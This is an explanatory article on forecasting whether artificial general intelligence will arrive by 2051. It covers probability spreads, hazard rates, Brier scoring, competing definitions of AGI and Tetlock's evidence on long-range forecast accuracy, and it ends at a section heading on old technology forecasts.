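# Forecasting artificial general intelligence within 25 years, and the limits of long-range prediction

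## The question and how a forecast is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, from writing and programming to scientific research and management. Exact definitions differ, sometimes enough to move a forecast by decades. The question is whether AGI will exist within about 25 years, which from late 2026 means by the end of 2051, and how far anyone can know the answer in advance.

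For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel of AI experts estimated the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also estimated the year this would happen, if it happened at all. The median estimates were 80% and 2050.

Research on forecasting is often thought to rule out such answers. In a Foreign Policy article excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), the political scientists Mike Horowitz and Philip Tetlock wrote that most experts do only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps at predicting events five years ahead. Popular accounts state the claim more strongly. The first lesson in Commoncog's *Five Takeaways on Predictions (For The New Decade)* (2019) is that "Predictions more than five years out are no better than chance," which would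 make an answer of 2050 no better than a random guess.

The rule goes further than its main source, Tetlock's long study of political experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) points out that the study's main questions ran one, three or five years ahead, so it could not show that longer forecasts are futile. The rule also treats prediction as one activity, but a person who is hopeless at answering "In what year will AGI arrive?" may be tolerably good at answering "Will AGI have arrived by 2051?"

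### One spread, several answers

A usable forecast is a set of probabilities spread over possible dates, with some share left for the possibility that the event never comes. It also needs resolution criteria, a written rule that decides whether the event has happened. Take an invented forecaster, Ruth, who at the end of 2026 divides her probability for AGI like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Hazard rate per year |
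|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 28% | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 14% | 42% | 4.2% |
| 2041–2045 | 10% | 52% | 3.7% |
| 2046–2051 | 9% | 61% | 3.4% |
| After 2051, or never | 39% | | |

Ruth's median date, the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having happened, is the end of 2044. Her forecast reaches 42% by the end of 2040 and rises two points in each of the next four years. She gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. A window is the span of time a forecast covers, and she gives AGI a 61% chance of arriving in the 25-year window that ends with 2051. The most likely five-year period is 2031 to 2035. A journalist could therefore accurately report that Ruth thinks AGI is most likely in the early 2030s, that she expects it around 2044, or that she gives it one chance in ten this decade.

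Forecasters with the same median can give different probabilities for other years. Someone who was certain that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2048 could share Ruth's median but give a 0% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 100% chance by 2051.

Real forecasts have the same shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks "four years" is a poor summary of this forecast because almost everyone would hear "between three and five". He adds that academics may intend a named year as a median,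 but the public takes it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened.

Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had pushed back its forecast. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of these articles had compared its old modal year (the single most likely one) with newer medians. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. But comparing a mode with a median cannot measure that change, because in a skewed distribution the two can be years apart even when the forecaster has not changed his mind.

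The expert panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panel put the chance of that at about 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 if it does at 50%, which together give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel put the 75% point of the same conditional forecast at 2065, so the combined chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Still, a headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would overstate a chance of somewhat under one half.

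### Hazard rates

The last column of Ruth's table gives the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. She assigns 10 of her 100 points to the years through 2030. She puts 18 of the remaining 90, or a fifth, on the next five years, which works out to 4.4% a year. Between the early 2030s and the late 2040s, the points she assigns to each year fall by more than half, from 3.6 to 1.5, while the hazard rate falls only from 4.4% to 3.4%. Most of the drop in points reflects the growing chance that AGI has already arrived.

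If the hazard rate stays at the same value *f* for *T* years, the chance that the event happens at least once in that time is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear war. If the chance of war is 1% each year, independent from year to year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63.4%. They describe two common shortcuts that give the wrong answer. Some people add the yearly figures and get 100%, and others average them and get 1%. People may also anchor on their estimate for the first few years and barely raise it for longer periods.

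Converting a forecast into hazard rates exposes that last mistake. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and 12% by 2051 is implying, perhaps without noticing, that the hazard rate falls from 2.6% a year to about 0.1% after 2030. Something like a permanent ban could explain such a drop, but the forecaster should be able to name the reason.

### Dating an event and judging a window

Seismologists distinguish predicting an earthquake from estimating its probability. According to the United States Geological Survey (USGS), no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and its own scientists do not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. They instead calculate the probability that one will occur in a particular area within a certain number of years. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gives a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of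 magnitude 6.7 or greater in the region before 2043.

A constant hazard rate of about 4.2% a year would produce that figure over 30 years. Even someone who knew this rate exactly could offer no better date than a median about 16 years away, with an 80% interval from two and a half years to 54, because the timing is partly a matter of chance. That range is nearly useless for predicting the date, but the probability of the event within 30 years is still high enough to justify strengthening a bridge.

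AGI is harder to forecast than an earthquake because there are no past arrivals from which to estimate a hazard rate. The probability of AGI within 25 years depends heavily on that uncertain rate. A constant rate of 2% a year gives a probability of 40%, 5% gives 72%, and 10% gives 93%. Forecasting whether AGI will arrive within the window is therefore still hard, though easier than forecasting the date.

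Some disagreements about dates barely change the forecast for 25 years. If AGI has a constant 20% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the median arrival is about three years away. At 10%, it is about six and a half years away. People in the field dispute that gap at length, yet the probability of AGI within 25 years is more than 99% at the higher rate and 93% at the lower one.

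Forecasters seldom assume the same chance of AGI for every year. With a constant rate, a median four years away would leave only about 1% of the probability beyond 25 years, but Kokotajlo, who has that median, leaves at least 10%. Uncertainty about the hazard rate, the chance of AGI in a given year if it has not yet arrived, is enough to produce a long tail like his. A forecaster who gives equal weight to rates of 10% and 1% a year starts with an average of 5.5%. After ten years without AGI, the lower rate would be more credible, and the average would fall to 3.5%. For earthquakes, time without an event has the opposite effect. ABC7 News reported in *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* that a newer USGS study raised the Bay Area figure to 74% because more time had passed without a major earthquake and stress had kept building in the faults. Whether another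 year without AGI should raise or lower the estimate for the following year depends on what one thinks is delaying it.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

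The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes/no question, let *f* be the stated probability and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is (*f* − *o*)², averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose Ruth gives an 80% chance that an AI model will be released by June, 30% that a bill will pass and 60% that a chip factory will open. The model is released, the bill fails and the factory does not open. Her errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the average is 0.163. If she had answered 50% each time, she would have scored 0.25 whatever happened.

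Some tournaments use a second scale. The scoring rules in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), from the public forecasting site GJ Open, square the gap for "yes" and the gap for "no" and add the results. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens then scores 0.18, compared with 0.09 on the one-outcome scale. Ruth's 0.163 becomes 0.327, and a constant 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. A score of 0.3 is therefore worse than always forecasting 50% on the one-outcome scale, but clearly better on the two-outcome scale.

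Even perfect calibration does not bring the score to zero. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculated scores for perfectly calibrated forecasters on the two-outcome scale used by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, in its 2011 to 2015 forecasting tournament. Someone who is always 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, scores 0.32, roughly the middle of that field. At 93%, the score is about 0.13, close to the best in the tournament.

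Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and states *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest, and so best, when *f* equals *p*. For someone who believes the chance is 70%, stating 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% has one of 0.30. If the gap were not squared, the expected scores would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so forecasters seeking the best score would exaggerate.

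Scoring and calibration cannot settle who is right about AGI. If it arrives by 2051, Ruth's 61% will score 0.15 and a sceptic's 20% will score 0.64. If it does not, they will score 0.37 and 0.04. One outcome cannot show whether the better score came from judgement or luck, and calibration has no meaning for a single event. The forecast range, which is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, is also long. niplav, a writer on forecasting, classes anything over ten years as long-term. "AGI by 2051" could resolve early if the answer is yes, but a no takes the full 25 years. Anyone who wants to know now how far to trust Ruth has to look at her record on other questions, mostly with much shorter ranges, and decide how much of that skill carries over.

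Forecasters fill in a table like hers in four main ways. They take base rates from how often comparable things have happened, ask people who may know, extend measured trends, or model the causes of progress, such as computing power and spending. Many combine these methods. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, corrects a causal model's output using his own judgement. In January 2026 this correction brought his median for AGI forward by a year and a half.

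## What would count as artificial general intelligence

Two forecasters can agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2040 and still give different probabilities for AGI, because they use different tests. The tests differ on whether AI must do physical work as well as desk work, whether it must be cheaper than a person, and who decides that AGI has arrived. Several don't specify who decides.

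Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are easier to compare using an imagined system, here called the desk system. It does everything a person can do at a computer, better than the best human specialists, but it cannot control a robot, and its work costs ten times as much as a person's. Many people would readily call it AGI, but it would not meet the definitions used in some of the most quoted forecasts.

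### Surveys and expert panels

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, using two descriptions of human-level AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts asked participants to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. It also told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a machine that could do a plumber's job counts even if nobody hires it. Participants had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their predicted dates don't account for the chance that, for example, a large war halts AI research.

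Other participants answer a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which "all occupations are fully automatable," meaning that developers could build machines to do any given job better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the researchers' 50% dates in the latest round were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, and that the survey team cannot fully explain the gap. FAOL should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

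The desk system fails both tests because "every task" and "all occupations" include plumbing and nursing, and because the system is too expensive even for the work it can do. The survey does not score its participants, however, so nobody would have to decide whether the system qualifies. AI Impacts can therefore use a definition that would be impossible to check in practice, since no one could test a machine on every task.

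The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which gave the conditional median of 2050, used a definition that excludes physical work. A commercially available AI system must outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform." The standard is human performance in 2025, so later improvements by workers do not raise it. Running the system must cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor."

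The desk system easily meets the ability requirement but costs too much to qualify. If its cost halved, it would qualify with no change in what it can do.

A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as arriving in the first year that a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks." This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the top and drops the cost limit. The desk system would pass this test. Under both definitions, the panel judges whether a system qualifies. Anyone who repeats the 2050 median with the footnote's wording is therefore applying it to a different test.

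### Prediction platforms

Metaculus, a site that collects and scores public forecasts, has tried to avoid this kind of argument by naming specific tests. One of its two main questions now asks about "weakly general AI." An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, used the stronger name for the same set of tasks, all of which a typical college-educated person should find easy:

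- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages
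- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

A single system has to do all four, and it must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report what it is doing in the game. A developer could not meet this standard by combining four specialised programs.

The rules set no conditions on cost or robots, so the desk system has the abilities it needs. It could still fail on a technicality, because the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the public internet probably had more than that in its data. This condition concerns how a developer built the system, so a system that breaks it fails however good it is at mathematics.

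The site's other main question, on the "first general AI system," has stricter criteria. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, lists them in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are actively trying to expose the machine. It must answer at least 90% of interview-level programming problems correctly with its first answer. It must also do well on a large set of questions from many academic fields and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions.

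The model car requirement excludes the desk system, whatever its price. The criteria allow developers to supply suitable robot arms, but the AI must be able to use them.

The rules for the academic questions seem to have loosened. Manifold's copy requires 75% accuracy in every subject as well as 90% on average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from March 2026 that requires only the average. A system that did badly in one subject could therefore pass now when it would have failed before. The change is small, but early and recent forecasts on the same question may not refer to exactly the same event.

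This question resolves on whichever comes first: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement by its developers," or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he selects. The developer, which has the most to gain from a yes, could therefore resolve the question without a public test. But it would have to claim credibly that its system meets these particular criteria, and a general announcement of AGI would not be enough.

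Looser wording leaves much more to the judge's discretion. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* described AGI as the ability to understand, learn and apply intelligence to many kinds of problem, "much like a human being." It didn't specify a score to reach or a task to complete. The desk system would seem to qualify, but a generous reader might have said the same of a chatbot from 2025.

### Company decisions and profits

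The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone on the way to AGI, the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. The definition relies on this choice instead of a list of tests. It leaves out physical work, and cost matters only if it affects the company's choice.

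Whether a company would choose the desk system over its engineers depends on its circumstances. On a fixed budget, a company that gave up its engineers would get about a tenth as much work done, though of higher quality. A company racing a competitor might have money to spare but too few good engineers to hire, and might decide the expensive system was worth more. Outsiders would have to guess which a company would choose, because no company is likely to face such an all-or-nothing decision.

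OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI financially. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that their agreement set the threshold at systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. OpenAI's board would decide when to declare AGI, but a revised agreement announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. The profit threshold made sense in a contract about dividing revenue, but it is a poor guide to ability. A mediocre assistant with a billion users could reach it, while the desk system might earn far less if customers bought its work only where human experts were scarce.

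| Definition | What it measures | Physical work counts | Cost counts | Who decides | Does the desk system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Yes | Yes, must be cheaper than people | Nobody | No |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Yes | Yes, must be cheaper than people | Nobody | No |
| Expert panel's AGI | Desk occupations | No | Yes, up to five times a worker | Majority of the panel | No |
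| Weakly general AI | Four tests on a screen | No | No | Demonstration or developers, with a vote if disputed | Yes, if its training data comply |
| First general AI system | Three tests on a screen and a model car | Yes | No | Demonstration, developers or a vote | No |
| Automated coder | A company's choice between engineers and AI | No | Indirectly | No named judge | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Profit | No | Indirectly | OpenAI's board, later with an expert panel | Unclear |

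Kokotajlo's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so the desk system would count. Suppose that system appeared in 2035, and competent, affordable robots only in 2055. Kokotajlo would say that AGI had arrived well inside the 25-year window, while a survey participant thinking of HLMI would say that it had missed the window by several years, even though both could have predicted exactly the same events.

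### Whether AGI already exists

In 2025 the dispute was still mostly about future systems. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved as "No." But high test scores had already led people to ask whether existing systems qualified. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model roughly matched people on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and most earlier AI systems did badly on.

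François Chollet, who created the test and co-founded the ARC Prize, which is based on it, wrote at the time that passing it did not amount to AGI and that he did not think o3 was AGI yet. As long as AI fails puzzles that ordinary people solve, there is good reason to doubt that it matches people in general. Passing the test removes that reason for doubt, but it does not show whether the same model could do an accountant's or a lawyer's job for a month, and a puzzle score alone would not meet any of the definitions in the table.

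The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has also long asked for more than high scores. In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, he described AGI as flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. He offered a bet on five tasks, including understanding a film, writing long, bug-free programs and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk would win if AI managed three of them by 2029. The desk system could not cook, but Musk would still win the bet with it, because the other four tasks need no robot.

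Some researchers think AGI already exists. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 23 of them (22.3%) answered that AGI exists. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 31%. An online poll may also attract people with strong views, which the interval does not account for. Playtech cautions that the poll does not represent a consensus of the scientific community.

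The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-qualified person, including tasks outside its original training. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* nonetheless treats the split as a sign that researchers still disagree about the definition. Because a wide range can still have large gaps, two researchers could agree about every strength and weakness of a current model and answer differently, depending on how much those gaps matter to them. Of the sample, 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

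The lower bar probably makes the forecast dates earlier as well. Two-thirds of the Cybernews sample thought that AGI already existed or would within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who had a much stricter definition, gave only a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, even assuming it comes this century. The gap probably reflects both the different definitions and the different people polled, so it is not simply a disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

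### Whether the threshold matters

One response to the confusion is to design a better test. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says AGI has become "a term of hype" and proposes a new version of the Turing test. *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that crossing a threshold of ability, however well defined, would not by itself cause sudden consequences.

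Their argument starts from the premise that people care about AGI because of its expected effects on jobs, economic growth and safety. A test can examine only the system, but those effects also depend on firms redesigning their work, developers building usable products, and laws changing. These changes happen at the speed of human institutions and may take decades. So when a company announces that it has built AGI, by whatever definition, businesses and governments learn little about what to do next.

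Narayanan and Kapoor contrast artificial general intelligence with the atomic bomb. A single explosion proved that the bomb worked, and its military importance was obvious at once. They think people will be able to tell only in retrospect which AI system transformed the economy. In discussing danger, they similarly distinguish a system's capability from its power, which also depends on what people allow the system to control.

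The desk system fits their account fairly well. It would be a major scientific achievement, but at ten times the cost of a worker, it would replace few people in its first year. Its effect on employment would depend more on how fast its price fell than on when it passed a test.

A fixed test is still useful for forecasting. Nothing happens to a family on the day its income crosses the poverty line, but statisticians need a line to compare one year with another. Similarly, a written test for AGI lets two forecasters find out whether they really disagree and whether either has changed her mind since last year. Without one, nobody could score their forecasts. The test has to stay the same for this to work. The forecasts are also only about passing that test, so someone who mainly wants to know about unemployment in 2040 would do better to forecast unemployment directly.

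The claim that consequences arrive slowly is also weaker for AI research than for the rest of the economy. An AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. If the model speeds up work on its successor, the effects could begin before anyone outside the company has access. The automated coder test is designed to detect this possibility, so it is a better guide to what happens next than a broader test that also requires AI to build a model car. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that research has slow steps too, such as running large experiments, and that faster coding removes only one of them.

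## How forecast accuracy falls with distance

Forecasters who agree on a test for AGI still have to judge whether any system will pass it in the next 25 years. Very few people have put probabilities on events that far ahead, and fewer have checked them afterwards. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from forecasts of a few months to five years, including those in Tetlock's study of political experts, the main source of the five-year rule.

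### The source of the five-year rule

For that study, called Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock began asking experts in the late 1980s to forecast political and economic events. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting: The Art and Science of Prediction* (2015), 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism made 82,361 forecasts. Participants typically chose among three outcomes. For example, Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that they might divide ten points among a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position and growing stronger.

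Because each question had three possible outcomes, random guessing would be right a third of the time. Tetlock compared the experts with this baseline and with simple rules, such as assuming that past rates of change would continue.

The experts did badly. According to the same review, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not happen. Kokotajlo writes that many experts did worse than chance and all of them did worse than simple algorithms. Tetlock and colleagues agree that experts struggled to beat people from other fields, but deny that the project showed experts forecast no better than the chimp. Both accounts can be true, because a group's average can beat chance even when many of its members do not.

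Tetlock had less evidence about distance. He asked about periods of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 years, but by the time he published his book in 2005, only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains that the book therefore compares only forecasts of one or two years with a "long-term" group of mostly three to five. That comparison is too coarse to show the year in which skill runs out. Accuracy was lower in the longer group, but Muehlhauser found the difference smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the rule.

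Tetlock helped spread the stronger version. In *Superforecasting*, he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out." They added that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky hits. At the time, there was little evidence about ten-year forecasts at all. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that it is very hard to do appreciably better than random guessing at five years, and that people who manage it still do not beat simple extrapolation.

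Popular accounts dropped the qualifications. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the editors' introduction, describes experts as having difficulty beating a random guess about future events, and gives no time range. In Commoncog's version, every prediction beyond five years is no better than chance. Tetlock had reported only that accuracy fell toward chance, and five years was the longest range he had properly tested.

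The rule is still sensible for some questions. Muehlhauser thinks that probably nobody can beat chance at predicting which party will hold a majority two elections from now, but that judgement doesn't carry over to every event five years away.

### Forecasts of a year or less

Tetlock next ran the Good Judgment Project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Their team won the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. Each year the team named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, so luck cannot explain most of their success.

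The questions generally ran for more than a month and less than a year, and most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. The project therefore has no direct evidence about five years, let alone 25. It did measure accuracy in more detail over short ranges, using a statistic that equals 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect discrimination between events that happen and events that don't. Muehlhauser reproduces the results from an unpublished report:

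| Days before the question closed | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| About 375 | Roughly at chance | Substantially better than chance |
| About 125 | Less accurate than superforecasters | About as accurate as at 375 days |
| Almost none | Almost always right | Almost always right |

Other comparisons from the project gave similar results. Kokotajlo quotes the finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Tetlock gave the figures as 400 days and 80 days.

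On these questions, ordinary forecasters lost their skill after about one year, much sooner than the five-year rule predicts. Superforecasters lost hardly any between four months and a year, so no single time limit fits both groups. Muehlhauser thinks the superforecasters' results are at least compatible with a slow decline over longer ranges, though he stresses that nobody can know this from the tournament.

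Forecast scores improve near a question's deadline partly because less time remains for the event to happen, even if forecasters have learned nothing new about its causes. Suppose a government is known to have a 2% chance of falling in any month. A year before the deadline, the right forecast is about a 22% chance that it will fall by then, with an expected Brier score of 0.17. If it is still standing a month before the deadline, the right forecast is 2%, with an expected score of 0.02.

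### A test over 25 years

Expert Political Judgment also included some much longer-range questions, which Tetlock had added as a sideline because few people expected to find any skill at that distance. Their deadlines arrived in 2022, and the resulting study by Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen is the closest thing to a test of a 25-year forecast.

In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, almost all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A country counted if it officially declared that it had nuclear weapons and had carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to a secessionist movement or have its border with a neighbour redrawn.

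Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. They wanted questions of moderate difficulty, on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change in 25 years. Naming the US president 25 years ahead would be too hard, while predicting whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon would be too easy.

The forecasts were made under poor conditions. Participants spent about an hour on the nuclear questions and had to make three estimates for each candidate. They could answer only in steps of 10%, and had to enter any probability below 5% as zero. As a result, 65% of the estimates were zero. The specialists were people who had made the subject a large part of their careers. On nuclear weapons, they were 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997, and on borders they were 9 of the 34. The rest were well-educated generalists.

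Tetlock and colleagues used the one-outcome Brier score to compare people with two mechanical forecasting rules. The first is to always predict no change. The second is to give every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that eventually changed. On the nuclear questions, for example, 5 of 42 cases resolved as "yes" within 25 years (India in the 1988 round, and Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds), so the second rule gives every candidate a 12% chance. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that figure at the time.

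| Subject and range | Share that changed | Always "no change" | Knows the share | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
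| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse with distance partly because more things have time to happen, which makes "no" a less safe answer. It is therefore fairer to compare scores within a row. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had half the error of the forecaster who knew the share. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the rest, while generalists had given 52% and 13%.

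When the specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so their success did not come from warning about everyone.

Specialist knowledge made no measurable difference to forecasts of border changes. At 25 years, specialists assigned an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened and generalists assigned 41%, while both assigned 14% to those that did not. Both groups were well ahead of the mechanical forecasters at 5 and 10 years, but by 25 years their lead over the one given the share had shrunk to 0.02. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on the nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that bomb engineering gives experts firmer principles to work from than border politics does.

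Two smaller results also matter for 25-year estimates. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised that figure for the longer periods by less than a constant hazard rate would imply. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, apparently because individual errors were largely random and cancelled out.

The study is too small to be strong evidence on its own. All the nuclear "yes" results come from just three countries. The statistical test of the specialists' lead treats 126 combinations of country and period as independent, although each country contributes three overlapping periods in each round. A sceptic could say that the specialists had one good idea, about South Asia and North Korea, which happened to prove right. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked fairly easy questions in a calm period. Even so, experts who spent minutes on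 each country beat a well-informed baseline over 25 years, which should not happen if all forecasts beyond five years are guesswork.

Tetlock and colleagues also projected the errors forward. On their curves, border forecasts become no better than a constant 50% just after 50 years, while nuclear specialists' forecasts remain better for a century. But a constant 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. On borders at 25 years, always answering "no", which takes no skill, scored 0.23, better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% earns.

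### Why longer questions can look easier

Two public websites have enough old forecasts for a comparison of ranges up to about ten years. On PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, hobbyists write and judge their own questions. Metaculus has stricter rules, and its public data show the community's combined forecast instead of each person's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed both sites and found this on PredictionBook:

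| Forecast range | Number of forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

In a sample of 798 Metaculus questions, accuracy fell slightly with distance. Scores worsened from 0.151 for forecasts under a year to 0.167 and 0.169 for two longer groups. Other data, taken at face value, suggest that people predict the distant future better than the next few months.

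niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* mostly resolves the puzzle by comparing forecasts on the same question. On both sites, forecasts made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate. Across different questions, how far ahead a forecast was made had almost no correlation with its error.

Two invented questions show how both results can hold. The first is whether a shaky coalition will survive the year. Forecasts on it score 0.25 a year ahead and 0.15 a month ahead. The second is whether the country will restore its monarchy within ten years. Forecasts on it score 0.03 ten years ahead and 0.01 one year ahead. Accuracy improves on each question as the date approaches. But the three forecasts made a year or less ahead average 0.14, far worse than the 0.03 for the forecast made ten years ahead. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because people ask different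 questions about the distant future, and many of those questions are easy to forecast.

The PredictionBook data fit this explanation. The long-range forecasts were more confident. If everyone had been perfectly calibrated, the expected score would have been 0.138 for forecasts under a year and 0.118 for those over five, which suggests that the longer questions had more obvious answers. The mix of frequent and occasional users was similar at every range, so the long-range forecasts did not come from a better group of people.

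The way questions close probably adds to the effect. A question like "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve early if the answer is yes, but has to stay open until 2030 if the answer is no. A disproportionate share of the forecasts made long before resolution will therefore be on questions whose answer is no.

Users of both sites still overestimated how often events would happen, and on PredictionBook the gap was clearest at longer ranges. Rethink Priorities suspects that people are reluctant to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and is years away. It fitted a rough correction to half of the PredictionBook data, and the version for ranges above five years would cut the invented forecaster Ruth's 61% for AGI by 2051 to about 41%. The correction isn't reliable enough to apply to her forecast, because it did not work especially well on the other half of the data and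 mostly reflects whatever hobbyists chose to ask about. But it does show that PredictionBook users' long-range forecasts tended to be too high.

These data also cannot show how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. When niplav fitted curves to all the PredictionBook forecasts together, one type of curve reached chance accuracy at 18 years and another at 75 days.

### Old forecasts of technology

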